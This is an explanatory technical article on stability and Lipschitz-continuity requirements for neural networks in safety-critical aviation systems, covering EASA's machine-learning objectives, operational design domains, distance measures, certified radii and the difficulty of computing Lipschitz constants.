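# Input Robustness and Lipschitz Smoothness of Neural Networks Across an Operating Domain and at Its Edge

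## The requirement that small input changes produce small output changes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. It takes a list of numbers, such as an aircraft's speed and altitude or the brightness of every pixel in a camera image, and returns another list, such as a control command, a predicted climb rate, or a score for each of several classes. Training adjusts the constants until the outputs agree with a large set of examples, and the constants normally stay fixed afterward.

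Engineers who put a neural network into an aircraft, a car or a medical device usually want small changes in its input to produce only small changes in its output, a property they take for granted in most conventional equipment. They want this throughout the network's operating domain, which is the set of conditions, specified as parameters and their allowed ranges, in which the network must work. Standards call this the operational design domain (ODD). A small change to an input, such as sensor noise, is called a perturbation. A network is stable if perturbations of a stated size change its output by no more than a stated tolerance.

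Almost every network in use is continuous in the strict mathematical sense, because it is a chain of additions, multiplications and simple continuous functions. But a continuous function can be very steep. If the output climbs from 0 to 1 while the Mach number (the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound) goes from 0.2000 to 0.2001, a control engineer will call that a jump, even though the function is continuous. The requirement therefore has to limit how much the output can change for a given change in input. Its most common form is a ceiling on the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L such that the distance between any two outputs is at most L times the distance between their inputs.

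### Why engineers want it

No sensor reports an exact value. Suppose a network computes a control-surface angle from altitude, and the altimeter reading varies by up to 20 ft either way while the aircraft flies level. If the output changes by 0.01 degrees per foot, the noise moves the surface by up to 0.2 degrees, which nobody will notice. At 0.5 degrees per foot, the same noise moves it by up to 10 degrees.

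Testing gives another reason for the requirement. Suppose engineers test a network with two inputs at every hundredth of a Mach from 0 to 0.4 and every 100 ft from sea level to 15,000 ft. Strictly speaking, those 41 × 151 = 6,191 tests are evidence only about the points tested. A limit on how steeply the output can change extends that evidence to the points between them. If the limit is 2 units per hundredth of a Mach, then halfway between two neighbouring tested speeds, at a tested altitude, the output lies within 1 unit of both tested outputs. With conventional software, an engineer can also read the code and find the branches where behaviour changes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September that the behaviour of systems trained on data may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from system to component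 in the usual way. For these systems, limits on steepness have to provide some of the assurance that engineers used to get from reading the code.

In a feedback loop, a controller's output changes what its sensors measure next. In the simplest case, the controller measures an error and removes g times that error at each step, where g is the controller's steepness, so the new error is (1 − g) times the old one. With g = 0.5, the error halves each time. With g = 1.8, it changes sign at every step but still shrinks, to 80% of its previous size. With g = 2.2, it changes sign and grows by 20% at every step, so the system swings more and more widely until something else stops it. A network whose output changes only gradually with its input over nearly all its domain can still cause oscillation whenever the system enters one small steep region. The machine-learning handbook from ECSS (2024), the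 European body for space standards, illustrates robustness to input variation separately from robustness of a network-driven control loop. That separation seems right, since a change too small to matter in a single output can matter a good deal once it feeds back through the loop.

In December 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that accurate image classifiers were not smooth. They searched for the most damaging small change to each picture instead of adding random noise, and found changes invisible to a person that made the classifier assign the wrong class. A year later, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simple explanation. If each of n pixel values moves by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the wrong class's score, the effects add up to roughly ε times n times the average influence of a pixel. This total can be large because a photograph has a hundred thousand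 or more pixel values. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because most of its effects cancel.

Researchers studied sensitivity to small input changes mainly as a security problem. The safety concern is more basic, because a good score on test images does not show that a network is stable on inputs between and around them.

### Stability, accuracy and robustness

The three words overlap in everyday speech, and confusing them leads people to test the wrong property. Accuracy is closeness to the target function, the true or reference relation that the network is trained to reproduce. A network that returns 5 for every input is perfectly stable but useless for approximating a target that varies. A network can also match the target at all 6,191 test points and still have a spike between two of them.

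Accuracy implies a degree of stability if it holds everywhere, which is a strong assumption. Suppose the network stays within ε of the target function everywhere, and a given perturbation changes the target by at most δ. Then the same perturbation changes the network's output by at most δ + 2ε, because the network can be off by up to ε at both the original and the perturbed input. For example, if the true answer changes by 0.1 degrees and the network is always within 0.2 degrees of it, the output can change by at most 0.5 degrees. An ordinary test set measures accuracy only at the tested points, which is not enough to guarantee this bound.

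The same sum shows that a flatter network is not always better, because some target functions are steep. A wing's lift, for example, drops quickly at the stall, and a network that smooths over the drop is stable but inaccurate there. Engineers want a network whose output is not much steeper than the function it represents.

Robustness is the wider property of maintaining acceptable performance under adverse, unusual or hostile inputs. Fog in front of a runway camera, for example, is a large perturbation by any measure of pixel distance. A network that copes with it is robust, but a limit on how steeply the network's output changes with its input would not guarantee this.

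### The operating domain, by way of a flight envelope

"Everywhere in the domain" is only as clear as the description of the domain. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) give the most careful description for aviation in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, which they wrote alongside an industry effort to draft a certification standard. Their example is a flight envelope, the set of combinations of speed and altitude at which an aircraft must function.

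One component covers the takeoff regime, which is part of the envelope. It contains a neural network and the ordinary software that prepares the network's inputs and handles its outputs. The component's domain runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and from −1,300 ft to 15,000 ft. The lower altitude limit is negative because some land lies below sea level. There is too little takeoff data from below sea level to train on, so the network's domain covers the same speeds but only altitudes from 0 ft up. Between −1,300 ft and 0 ft, the component has to do its job without the network.

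Points in the interior of a domain are nominal. An edge case has exactly one parameter at an allowed extreme. A corner case lies where extremes meet, and it may be feasible, and so part of the domain, or infeasible. Anything outside is an outlier. Because the network and the component have different domains, the same point can belong to different categories:

| Mach number and altitude | For the network | For the whole component |
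|---|---|---|
| 0.225 at 14,000 ft | Nominal | Nominal |
| 0.1 at 0 ft | Edge case | Nominal |
| 0.4 at 0 ft | Corner case | Edge case |
| 0.4 at −1,300 ft | Outlier | Feasible corner case |
| 0 at 15,000 ft | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case |

The last row is infeasible because an aircraft at Mach 0 is standing on a runway, and there are no runways at 15,000 ft. Kaakai and colleagues require the network to behave correctly on nominal points, edge cases and feasible corner cases. They exclude outliers, including infeasible corner cases, from its training data.

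The formal definition of a corner case requires "at least one" parameter to be at its extreme, which would make every edge case a corner case, although the categories are supposed to be disjoint. Elsewhere in the paper, an infeasible corner has two or more parameters at their extremes, and the corner cases in the example all have two. Reading the definition as "two or more" keeps the scheme consistent.

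The shape of the domain creates a less obvious gap. The takeoff domain is missing its top-left corner, so it is an irregular pentagon with one sloping side. A point on that side is on the boundary even though neither its speed nor its altitude is at an extreme value. Strictly by the definitions, it is neither an edge case nor a corner case, and a tester who checks only the minimum and maximum of each parameter will miss it. Real domains have many such sides because physical limits tend to link parameters.

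The phrase "edge case" may also confuse readers who work on self-driving cars. Kaakai and colleagues note that their usage differs from that of UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products. In self-driving, an edge case is generally a rare or surprising situation, such as a person in a costume crossing the road, and it need not lie near the limit of any measured parameter.

The scheme also allows for mistakes in drawing the boundary. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 on takeoff, so a domain defined without them in mind may have to be extended to Mach 0.5 once the system is in service. Inliers and novelties are harder to detect. An "inlier" is a bad data point that looks normal, as when a scaling error turns 20,000 ft into 2,000 ft. A "novelty" looks normal because the domain lacks a parameter. For example, a network with no input for air temperature can receive two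 ordinary values and return a response suited to different weather. Stability does not protect against either problem, because the input lies inside the domain and a smooth network can still return a wrong answer there.

### What EASA asks of applicants

EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning, Issue 02 (March 2024), states the requirement most explicitly. It covers systems that assist people or work as a team with them, and consists largely of numbered objectives. Each has an "anticipated means of compliance", the agency's early view of what evidence would satisfy the objective.

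Under the central objective, LM-12, the applicant should verify the trained model's stability and document the result, "covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD". The constituent is the component that contains the network. The evidence should come from verification cases that apply the perturbations the applicant anticipates in operation, such as sensor noise, and that include nominal points, edge cases, corner cases and singular points. In mathematics, a singular point is an input at which a function or its slope is not well defined, as with longitude at the North Pole.

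EASA sets no numerical limits in LM-12. The applicant must determine how large the perturbations are, presumably from the sensors' specifications, and how much change in the output the rest of the system can tolerate. Two applicants could correctly choose limits that differ by a factor of a hundred and both meet the objective.

The words "whole" and "constituent" also cause a problem. In the flight-envelope example, the component's domain includes the strip below sea level, where the network was not trained and should receive no inputs. Read literally, LM-12 requires evidence that the network is stable even there. The sensible reading is that the network must be stable wherever it operates and the component must handle the rest of its domain, but an applicant would want to settle this with the agency early.

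If "output" means the label, a classifier that sorts a connected domain into two classes logically cannot meet this requirement at every point. It must switch from one class to the other somewhere, and an arbitrarily small perturbation can flip the label of a point close enough to that decision boundary. The requirement makes sense for the scores that determine the label, or for labels at points where the correct class is not in doubt.

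LM-13 deals with robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow and fog in EASA's examples for computer vision. Its test cases go beyond those of LM-12 by including inputs from outside the domain and "adversarial" inputs, which do not follow from any requirement but may disrupt the network's behaviour. The adversarial inputs are similar to Szegedy's altered photographs, and EASA suggests that an optimisation program could search for them. It is sensible to separate LM-12 from LM-13 because random sensor noise seldom pushes an input in the worst direction, so a network that passes a noise test under LM-12 can still fail a deliberate search under LM-13.

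LM-11 also uses the word "stability", but it refers to the stability of the learning algorithm. To test this during development, engineers replace some training examples, add noise or labelling errors, or start the training from different random constants, and then check how much the resulting networks differ. The networks might all be smooth and still give different outputs for the same input, or the algorithm might produce the same steep network each time. LM-11 and LM-12 therefore need separate evidence.

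EASA repeats the stability and robustness objectives, as IMP-09 and IMP-10, for the version of the network that runs on the aircraft's hardware, because converting a trained network to another number format can change its outputs. Under another objective, LM-16, the applicant confirms that the stability evidence covers the whole domain. How to show this coverage is a large, separate question.

### The ISO/IEC vocabulary

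Outside aviation, the main reference is the international standard series ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods, which are techniques for proving a statement about every input in a region instead of testing some of them. It sets out four properties (stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability) and a criterion for judging each.

In formal verification, stability usually refers to whether the output stays within tolerance for every input in a region around a given point, such as within 0.005 Mach and 50 ft. Sensitivity usually refers to how far the output can move over that region, and relevance to which inputs account for the movement. An engineer who knows the sensitivity can determine stability for any tolerance, but sensitivity usually takes more computation.

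Reachability is a different kind of requirement because it concerns the network and its surroundings over many steps. A system meets the requirement if, with the network in control and starting from any state in a given set, it can never reach a state it must avoid. The controller with g = 2.2 shows why this needs separate treatment. Each of its corrections is a modest multiple of the error, so a one-step check with a generous tolerance would pass it, but the failure appears only over repeated steps of the loop.

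ISO and IEC treat stability as part of robustness, whereas EASA sets a separate objective for each. In slides from May 2023, EASA (2023) listed aligning its definitions with those of ISO/IEC 24029 among the tasks of MLEAP, its research project on approving machine-learning applications. Applicants who cite both documents should still say which definition of each term they are using.

### Which texts bind anyone

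The requirement is legally binding on very few projects. EASA states in the foreword to Issue 02 that the document is not definitive or detailed guidance. It can gain force for an individual project if EASA refers to it in a Certification Review Item, which records what EASA expects of that project. In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which extends the framework to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. EASA accepted comments until 12 August.

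Formal rules are further off. In November 2025 EASA published detailed proposed specifications on trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had yet to respond to them in September. A second proposal, to apply the general framework to individual branches of aviation, was still to come. EASA's terms of reference list the affected rules, which include those on aircrew, air traffic management, aerodromes and drone airspace, as well as all related certification specifications. EASA's specifications generally bind an applicant only once they become part of the agreed basis for a particular approval.

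The NPA responds to the European Union's AI Act, which is already in force and sets accuracy and robustness requirements for high-risk systems. The Act affects aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that rule-makers must take those requirements into account. The Act does not limit how much a network's output may change when its input changes.

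The industry standard that Kaakai and colleagues were helping to prepare has two names, ARP6983 at SAE International and ED-324 at EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft for public comment from 1 August 2025 until mid-September. Once published, the standard will be voluntary until a regulator accepts it as a way of showing compliance, as regulators have done with earlier standards for aviation software. The ISO/IEC 24029 series is also voluntary, including its planned third part on statistical methods.

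An older, more general requirement binds applicants today. Airworthiness rules for large aircraft require essential equipment to perform as intended under the aircraft's operating and environmental conditions, whether or not it contains a neural network. An applicant using a network must meet this requirement, but no binding text specifies the perturbation size, the tolerance or the method of proof, so the applicant has to choose them.

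## How continuity is stated as a measurable limit

The glossary in EASA's *Concept Paper* defines the stability of a model by a formula: if ‖x′ − x‖ < δ, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε. Here f is the network, the double bars stand for distance, both inputs belong to a set X, δ is the perturbation size, and ε is the tolerance. The formula does not fix the order in which δ and ε are chosen, and the order changes the meaning. If the applicant only has to find a small enough δ for any given ε, the formula expresses ordinary continuity, and almost every network passes. Objective LM-12 makes sense only if the applicant fixes one δ and one ε in advance, so that a network can fail.

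### Continuity and its modulus

A function is continuous at a point if, for every output tolerance above zero, there is a limit above zero on the size of input perturbations that keeps the output within that tolerance. This limit can be extremely small, so a continuous network's output can still change sharply between Mach 0.2000 and 0.2001.

Uniform continuity is stronger because, for each tolerance, one perturbation size has to work at every point of the domain. The function 1/x is continuous at every x above 0, but it is not uniformly continuous there because it steepens without limit as x approaches 0. On a domain that is bounded and includes its own edges, every continuous function is also uniformly continuous. Almost every network meets both definitions, and neither gives a numerical limit on how much the output can change for a given change in the input.

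The modulus of continuity, ω(r), is the largest output change that a perturbation of size r or less can cause anywhere in the domain. For example, airspeed at low speeds is calculated from the square root of the difference between two air pressures. At sea level, an error of 1 pascal in that difference changes the result by about 0.013 m/s for an aircraft moving at 64 m/s, but by 1.28 m/s for one at a standstill. So ω(1 pascal) is 1.28 m/s, set by the standstill end of the domain. Cutting the pressure error to a quarter only halves the worst speed error. As r shrinks to zero, ω(r) does too, but the ratio ω(r)/r grows without limit.

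A Lipschitz constant exists only if that ratio has an upper bound. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the condition to an 1864 study of Fourier series by Rudolf Lipschitz, which limited the change in output to a constant times some power of the change in input. Mathematicians now call this general version the Hölder condition, and the case where the power is one the Lipschitz condition. The airspeed formula satisfies the Hölder condition with a power of one half, but it has no Lipschitz constant on any domain that includes a standstill.

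Two limits on ω are in common use. A fixed tolerance bounds ω at one perturbation size, while a Lipschitz constant L bounds ω(r) by L × r at every perturbation size r.

### A ripple that passes one limit and fails the other

Suppose sensor noise of 0.01 Mach is allowed to change a network's output by at most 1 percentage point. As a fixed tolerance, this means any two speeds up to 0.01 Mach apart must give outputs at most 1 point apart. As a Lipschitz bound, it means the output can change by at most 100 points per Mach between any two speeds, however close or far apart they are.

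Suppose a network's output rises by 0.4 points per 0.01 Mach, with a ripple on top that climbs half a point within 0.0001 Mach. If the ripple is never more than half a point high, the output changes by at most 0.9 points over 0.01 Mach, so the network meets the fixed tolerance. But on the side of the ripple, the output climbs at about 5,000 points per Mach, fifty times the Lipschitz ceiling.

In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) call the fixed-tolerance requirement standard robustness and the other Lipschitz robustness. They write ε for the input distance and δ for the output tolerance, the reverse of EASA's usage. A network that satisfies Lipschitz robustness with constant L up to distance r also satisfies standard robustness with tolerance L × r. The converse fails because a fixed tolerance allows the same output change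 however little the input moves.

They also tested how much this matters in practice by training small two-layer networks on pictures of clothing and traffic signs, using a different robustness property for each network, and checking them on the test images with the verifier Marabou. The networks trained for Lipschitz robustness met the fixed tolerance on 100% of clothing images and 97% of traffic signs. Networks trained directly for the fixed tolerance met it on 65.8% and 24%, and those with ordinary training on 0.5% and 0%. None of the eight networks met the Lipschitz requirement on any image.

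That zero depends on the chosen ceiling. Casadio and colleagues say that some models meet a fixed tolerance without meeting a Lipschitz bound for any L. This can happen with functions in general, but Brau and colleagues point out that every feed-forward network built from standard layers, except attention layers, has some finite L. The eight networks were steeper than the ceiling near every image, but they would all have passed with a high enough ceiling. The more useful result is that training for the stricter property helped greatly with the weaker one.

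Standard robustness and Lipschitz robustness are easy to confuse. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes a verification property whose code has a parameter named "Lipschitz", but the property limits the output change by a fixed amount around each training point. The paper acknowledges that this is effectively standard robustness. A counterexample to the property also violates the Lipschitz bound, but a network can satisfy the property and still violate the bound. An assessor should therefore identify the property from its inequality rather than from the parameter's name.

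The choice between the two depends on how the output is used. If a person reads it from a display, half a point of ripple is harmless. In a feedback loop, whether the system settles depends on the steepness at small scales, and the rippled network could make an actuator chatter by half a point indefinitely without breaching the fixed tolerance. A Lipschitz bound can be too strict for the version of a network that runs on low-precision hardware, because the output moves in small steps and an input change as small as the hardware can represent may trigger one. A limit of L × distance plus one output step allows for this.

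### What the target function requires

A tolerance on how much the output can change over a small input step also limits how much it can change over a large one. The range from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 contains forty intervals of 0.01 Mach, so if the output can change by at most 1 point over each, it can change by at most 40 points over the whole range. This bound follows from the fixed tolerance alone and holds even if the output ripples.

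Suppose the network sets a control as a percentage of its full travel, and the correct setting rises from 20% at a standstill to 80% at Mach 0.4. That is a change of 60 points, but the requirement allows at most 40, so no network can both match the target function and meet the requirement. A network that meets the requirement must be wrong by at least 10 points at one of the two speeds, because its errors at the two speeds must total at least 20 points. More training data or a larger network will not reduce this minimum error.

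The engineers can relax the tolerance to 1.5 points per 0.01 Mach, if the rest of the system allows it, or keep the tolerance of 1 point and buy a better speed sensor, with noise of no more than 0.0067 Mach. If a conventional formula supplied the main trend and the network only a correction, the network would be flatter, but the control would still receive their sum, which is as steep as before.

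A limit of 1.5 points per 0.01 Mach is enough only if the target rises evenly. If the whole 60-point change happens between Mach 0.15 and Mach 0.25, the limit must be at least 6 points per 0.01 Mach there. Engineers can check for this before training, because any two examples set a minimum slope that the network must reach. If the correct outputs at Mach 0.20 and Mach 0.22 are 35% and 41%, a network that reproduces both must climb by at least 3 points per 0.01 Mach somewhere between them. Measurement error can cause false alarms in this check, especially when the two examples are at nearly the same speed.

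### Global, local and around one point

The Lipschitz constant of a function depends on which pairs of inputs are compared. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, define the local constant over a set X as the largest ratio of output distance to input distance among all pairs of different points in X. The same definition gives the global constant when X contains every input the formula could accept. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, use "global" differently. They call a function globally Lipschitz when the bound holds for all pairs in its domain, which may be only part of the input space. An aviation applicant needs the constant over the operating domain, which is local in the first sense and global in the second.

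A third version fixes one point and compares every nearby input with it. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, defines Lipschitz robustness this way, as do Casadio and colleagues. This version does not compare the nearby inputs with each other, so the output can still change steeply between them. Suppose the output is 0 at Mach 0.2, +0.9 points at Mach 0.2090 and −0.9 points at Mach 0.2091. Compared with the centre, both points are within a ceiling of 1 point per 0.01 Mach. Compared with each other, they differ by 1.8 points over 0.0001 Mach, which is 180 times the ceiling. This cannot happen if the bound holds around every point of the domain, because it would then also apply with either of those two points as the centre. A check around a few thousand test points does not rule it out.

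For a smooth function, the Lipschitz constant over a convex region equals the steepest slope in it, measured in the direction of fastest change. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. This equality can fail in a domain shaped like a horseshoe, whose tips are 1 unit apart across the gap but 20 units apart along the curve. A function with a slope of at most 1 everywhere inside can differ by 20 between the tips, so its constant over the horseshoe can be 20. Nazarov and colleagues note that the paper from which they took the definition left out the convexity condition, although its proof relied on it. Luo and colleagues remark that a network's domain can be assumed convex. That is reasonable when the domain is all the inputs a formula accepts, but an operating domain can have notches where physical limits interact. Wrongly assuming convexity matters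 only if a perturbation is large enough to jump across a notch.

### Distance and units

Nobody can state a Lipschitz constant for a network with several inputs without first choosing how to measure distance. Three choices are common. The maximum distance is the largest change in any single input, the sum distance adds all the changes together, and the Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of their squares. Units matter as well. Suppose an output rises by 100 points per Mach and by 4 points per 1,000 ft, over a domain from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 0 to 15,000 ft. Its constant, in percentage points per unit of distance, is then one of these:

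| Unit for each input | Maximum distance | Euclidean distance | Sum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mach and 1 ft | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| The full range of the domain | 100.0 | 72.1 | 60.0 |
| Sensor noise (0.01 Mach and 50 ft) | 1.2 | 1.02 | 1.0 |

Every row describes the same function. In raw units, altitude has little effect on the constant because one foot is a small change. When each input is scaled to run from 0 to 1 over its range, as is common for networks, altitude has more effect than speed. In the last row, one unit of distance equals the sensors' actual noise, so the constant can be compared directly with the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 point, the function passes under the sum distance and fails under the other two.

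If both sensors can be wrong by their full amount at once, the maximum distance is right and the function should fail. That may still be too pessimistic, because aircraft usually derive both altitude and Mach number from the same measurement of static pressure. The two errors are therefore linked, and some combinations inside the error rectangle will never occur. The choice of distance also affects how hard verification is. With the maximum or sum distance, the region around a point has flat sides that linear inequalities can describe, and Wurm uses this to bound the theoretical difficulty of checking piecewise-linear networks. The proof does not carry over to the round Euclidean region.

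Distance can also be relative. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2024), Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues at Airbus studied networks that predict 81 stresses in an aircraft structure from 216 loads. Working with structural experts, they required that each predicted stress change by at most 5% when each load varies by up to 5%. For predicted stresses of 10 or less, in normalised units, they used an absolute limit of 1 instead, because 5% of a near-zero stress would be impossible to meet. A prototype with very little training failed the requirement at 442 of 1,000 test points.

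The rule permits a change of 1 at a stress of exactly 10, but only 0.5 just above 10. It allows no perturbation to a load of exactly zero, although a real sensor can be off by a constant amount there. Percentages also depend on where the zero of the scale is. 5% of 20 °C is 1 degree, while 5% of the same temperature in kelvin is nearly 15. Even a perfect formula can fail when loads have opposite effects. If a stress equals 60a − 40b and both loads are 1, the stress is 20 and may change by 1, but raising a by 5% and lowering b by 5% changes it by 5. As with the 60-point swing, the problem is the requirement, and the remedy is to test it on the target function first.

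Text is harder still, because "cleared to land" and "not cleared to land" differ by one edit if edits are counted in words, while two wordings of the same clearance may differ by many. Different texts are always at least one edit apart, so every network meets the continuity definitions trivially. A score from 0 to 100 cannot change by more than 100 per edit, so having a Lipschitz constant does not distinguish one network from another. Engineers can instead measure distance between the lists of numbers into which a language model converts words, but most points between two such lists correspond to no possible text, and a small distance does not guarantee a similar meaning. Most language models also rely on attention layers, for which Brau and colleagues made an exception.

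### Scores, labels and the certified radius

The Lipschitz limit has to apply to a classifier's scores, because the label jumps at the decision boundary and so has no Lipschitz constant. Requiring the label to stay constant around every input would not be sensible either. Casadio and colleagues mention that image datasets contain "uncertain" images, for which a small perturbation should ideally change the class.

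A limit on the scores still protects the label wherever the winning class is well ahead. Suppose the list of scores has Lipschitz constant L, with Euclidean distance for both inputs and scores. A perturbation of size r can then move the list by at most L × r. The most damaging way to use up that movement is to lower the top score and raise the runner-up equally, by L × r/√2 each. The gap between them closes by √2 × L × r. As long as this is less than the margin, the label cannot change, so it is safe within a certified radius of

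margin / (L × √2).

Brau and colleagues give the general version. With the maximum distance, the factor √2 becomes 2, because both scores can move by the full L × r. With the sum distance, the factor becomes 1.

Suppose a runway camera's classifier gives "clear" a score of 7.2 and "occupied" a score of 4.4, with L = 2 and pixel values from 0 to 1. The margin is 2.8, and the certified radius is 2.8 / 2.83, or 0.99. This radius covers a change in one pixel from black to almost white. If the change is spread evenly over 100,000 pixel values, each can change by only 0.003, which is less than one step in an ordinary 256-level image.

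The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and often a poor one. If a steep region elsewhere in the input space raises the global constant to 20, the radius for this image drops to 0.099, although nothing near the image has changed. A local constant avoids this problem, but it holds only in the region where it was computed. If engineers know L only for inputs within 0.5 of the image, they can certify a radius of at most 0.5, however large the margin.

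A limit on L alone means little for a classifier, because dividing all the scores by 1,000 divides L by 1,000 without changing any label. The margin shrinks by the same factor, so the certified radius stays the same and is the better quantity to put in a requirement. Converting the scores to percentages also changes L, so an applicant has to specify whether the limit applies to the scores or the percentages. Luo and colleagues prove that softmax, the usual conversion, has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of one half, where some earlier work gave 1.

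The certificate does not guarantee that the label is correct. If there is a vehicle on the runway and the classifier labels the image "clear" with a margin of 2.8, the certificate guarantees that every image within 0.99 of it will also be labelled "clear". A large radius makes such an error harder to notice, since successive frames with slightly different noise will all get the same label. Researchers therefore usually report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly labelled and certified to a stated radius. If a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly and 880 of those have a radius of at least 0.5, its certified robust accuracy at 0.5 is 88%.

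### When the perturbation ball leaves the domain

The decision boundary is distinct from the edge of the operating domain. Suppose a classifier switches from "can still stop" to "committed to take off" at Mach 0.2, in a domain that runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4. An input at Mach 0.2 is on the decision boundary but midway between the domain's speed limits. An input at Mach 0.4 is an edge case, though small changes to it may not change its label.

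But the definitions have a problem at Mach 0.4, on the edge of the domain. They all refer to a perturbation ball, the set of inputs within some distance of a point, and half of the ball around a point on the edge lies outside the domain. At a right-angled corner of a two-parameter domain, three quarters of the ball lies outside. When ten parameters are all at their extremes, only about a thousandth of the ball lies inside.

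One remedy is to count only the perturbations that stay inside the operating domain. EASA's formula does this if X is the operating domain, because both inputs must belong to X. This is the simplest choice and needs no data from beyond the edge. However, it makes the requirement weakest at the edge and corner cases, which LM-12 specifically mentions. Sensor noise can also push a reading past the limit. An aircraft flying at Mach 0.40 may give a reading of 0.405, and a test restricted to the domain would omit that input. The restriction does no harm where readings cannot cross the limit. For example, a pixel cannot be brighter than its maximum value, and software can replace any reading above Mach 0.4 with 0.4 before it reaches the network.

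Another remedy is to widen the set of inputs by the size of the noise, so that the network must be stable up to Mach 0.41. Kaakai and colleagues allow a model's domain to be larger than the system's "to provide robustness". EASA accepts this only exceptionally, for one or a few parameters, and gives better performance as the reason. The wider set has its own edge, but this doesn't recreate the problem if the requirement keeps the true condition in the original domain and allows only the reading to fall in the wider one. No point at Mach 0.41 then needs to be perturbed. Testing stability between Mach 0.40 and 0.41 also requires no correct answers for those speeds, because it only compares the network's outputs with each other. Training the network to behave well at those speeds is harder, because without data it has to extrapolate.

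The third remedy is to exclude the edge, which *On the Conditions for Domain Stability for Machine Learning* (Pedroza, 2024) does through its definition of stability. A point of a set D is stable if the classifier gives it the right class and some ball around it lies entirely inside D, with the same class throughout. Let D be the takeoff domain, surrounded by all other speeds and altitudes. Every ball around a point at Mach 0.4, however small, contains speeds above 0.4 and so extends outside D. The point therefore cannot be stable, whatever the classifier does. For this reason, Pedroza favours open sets, which contain none of their edge points.

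The exclusion depends on the surrounding space. The ball contains only points of that space, so if the space is the operating domain and D is one class within it, the ball around Mach 0.4 stops at 0.4 and the point can be stable, as in the first remedy. The definition also sets no minimum radius, so a point at Mach 0.399999 can qualify with a ball a millionth of a Mach wide, too small to cover noise of 0.01. Because the classifier in the proofs is correct by assumption on each of its sets, the results describe the shape of those sets and do not show how steep a trained network is.

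To guard against real noise by exclusion, engineers would have to remove a strip of the domain as wide as the noise. In the takeoff example, that strip contains the start of every takeoff roll, at Mach 0. The excluded share of the domain also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Removing 5% of the range of one input leaves 95% of the domain, but removing 5% of the range of each of 20 independent inputs leaves 36%.

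A domain's limits may need different treatment. At Mach 0, if the air-data system outputs zero whenever the measured pressure difference is negative, no reading can fall below the limit, so counting only perturbations inside the domain is exact. At Mach 0.4, the aircraft can go faster and the sensor will measure the higher speed, so the set of readings should extend at least 0.01 Mach past the limit, unless software caps the reading first.

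## Calculating how steep a trained network can be

After choosing a distance and a ceiling, an engineer still has to find the trained network's Lipschitz constant L. Most networks consist of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of trained weights, adds constants called biases, and passes every result through a simple activation function. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive and off when it is negative.

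### The steepest gradient

In a convex region, L equals the steepest slope. The straight line from x to y stays inside the region, and the output's total change along it is the sum of the changes over many small steps. Each change is at most the steepest slope times the length of the step, so the total is at most the steepest slope times the distance from x to y. This shows that L is no larger than the steepest slope. It is also no smaller, because two inputs very close together at the steepest point can have a ratio of output change to distance arbitrarily close to that slope.

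With several inputs, the output has a slope for each one, and the list of these slopes is called the gradient. The size of the gradient depends on how distance is measured. For Euclidean distance, it is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. For the maximum distance, it is the sum of the slopes' absolute values, because all the inputs can move by the full amount at once. For the sum distance, it is the largest of those absolute values. With several outputs, the slopes form a matrix called the Jacobian, and the steepness is the largest factor by which this matrix can multiply a perturbation's length.

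A ReLU network has a kink, and usually no gradient, wherever a neuron's input is exactly zero. Between the kinks it is linear, so L is the steepest gradient among the linear pieces in the region. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) proved a general version of this for functions with kinks and several outputs.

Software can report a wrong slope at a kink. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, so it reports a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis showed that such errors are harmless for networks in "general position". For a network with a single input, this means that no two neurons have their kinks at the same point. Almost every set of weights meets this condition, but networks built by hand often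 do not.

### Why an exact answer can take too long

Suppose a network has one hidden layer and one output. Only neurons that are on contribute to the gradient, and each adds its own fixed vector. Finding L means finding the set of neurons that can be on together and whose vectors have the longest sum. With 60 neurons, there may be 2⁶⁰ combinations, about a billion billion.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that finding L is NP-hard even for these networks. They constructed networks in which every on-off combination occurs, so that finding L also solves a quadratic optimisation problem already known to be NP-hard. Nobody has found an efficient method for any NP-hard problem, and finding one would yield efficient methods for thousands of others.

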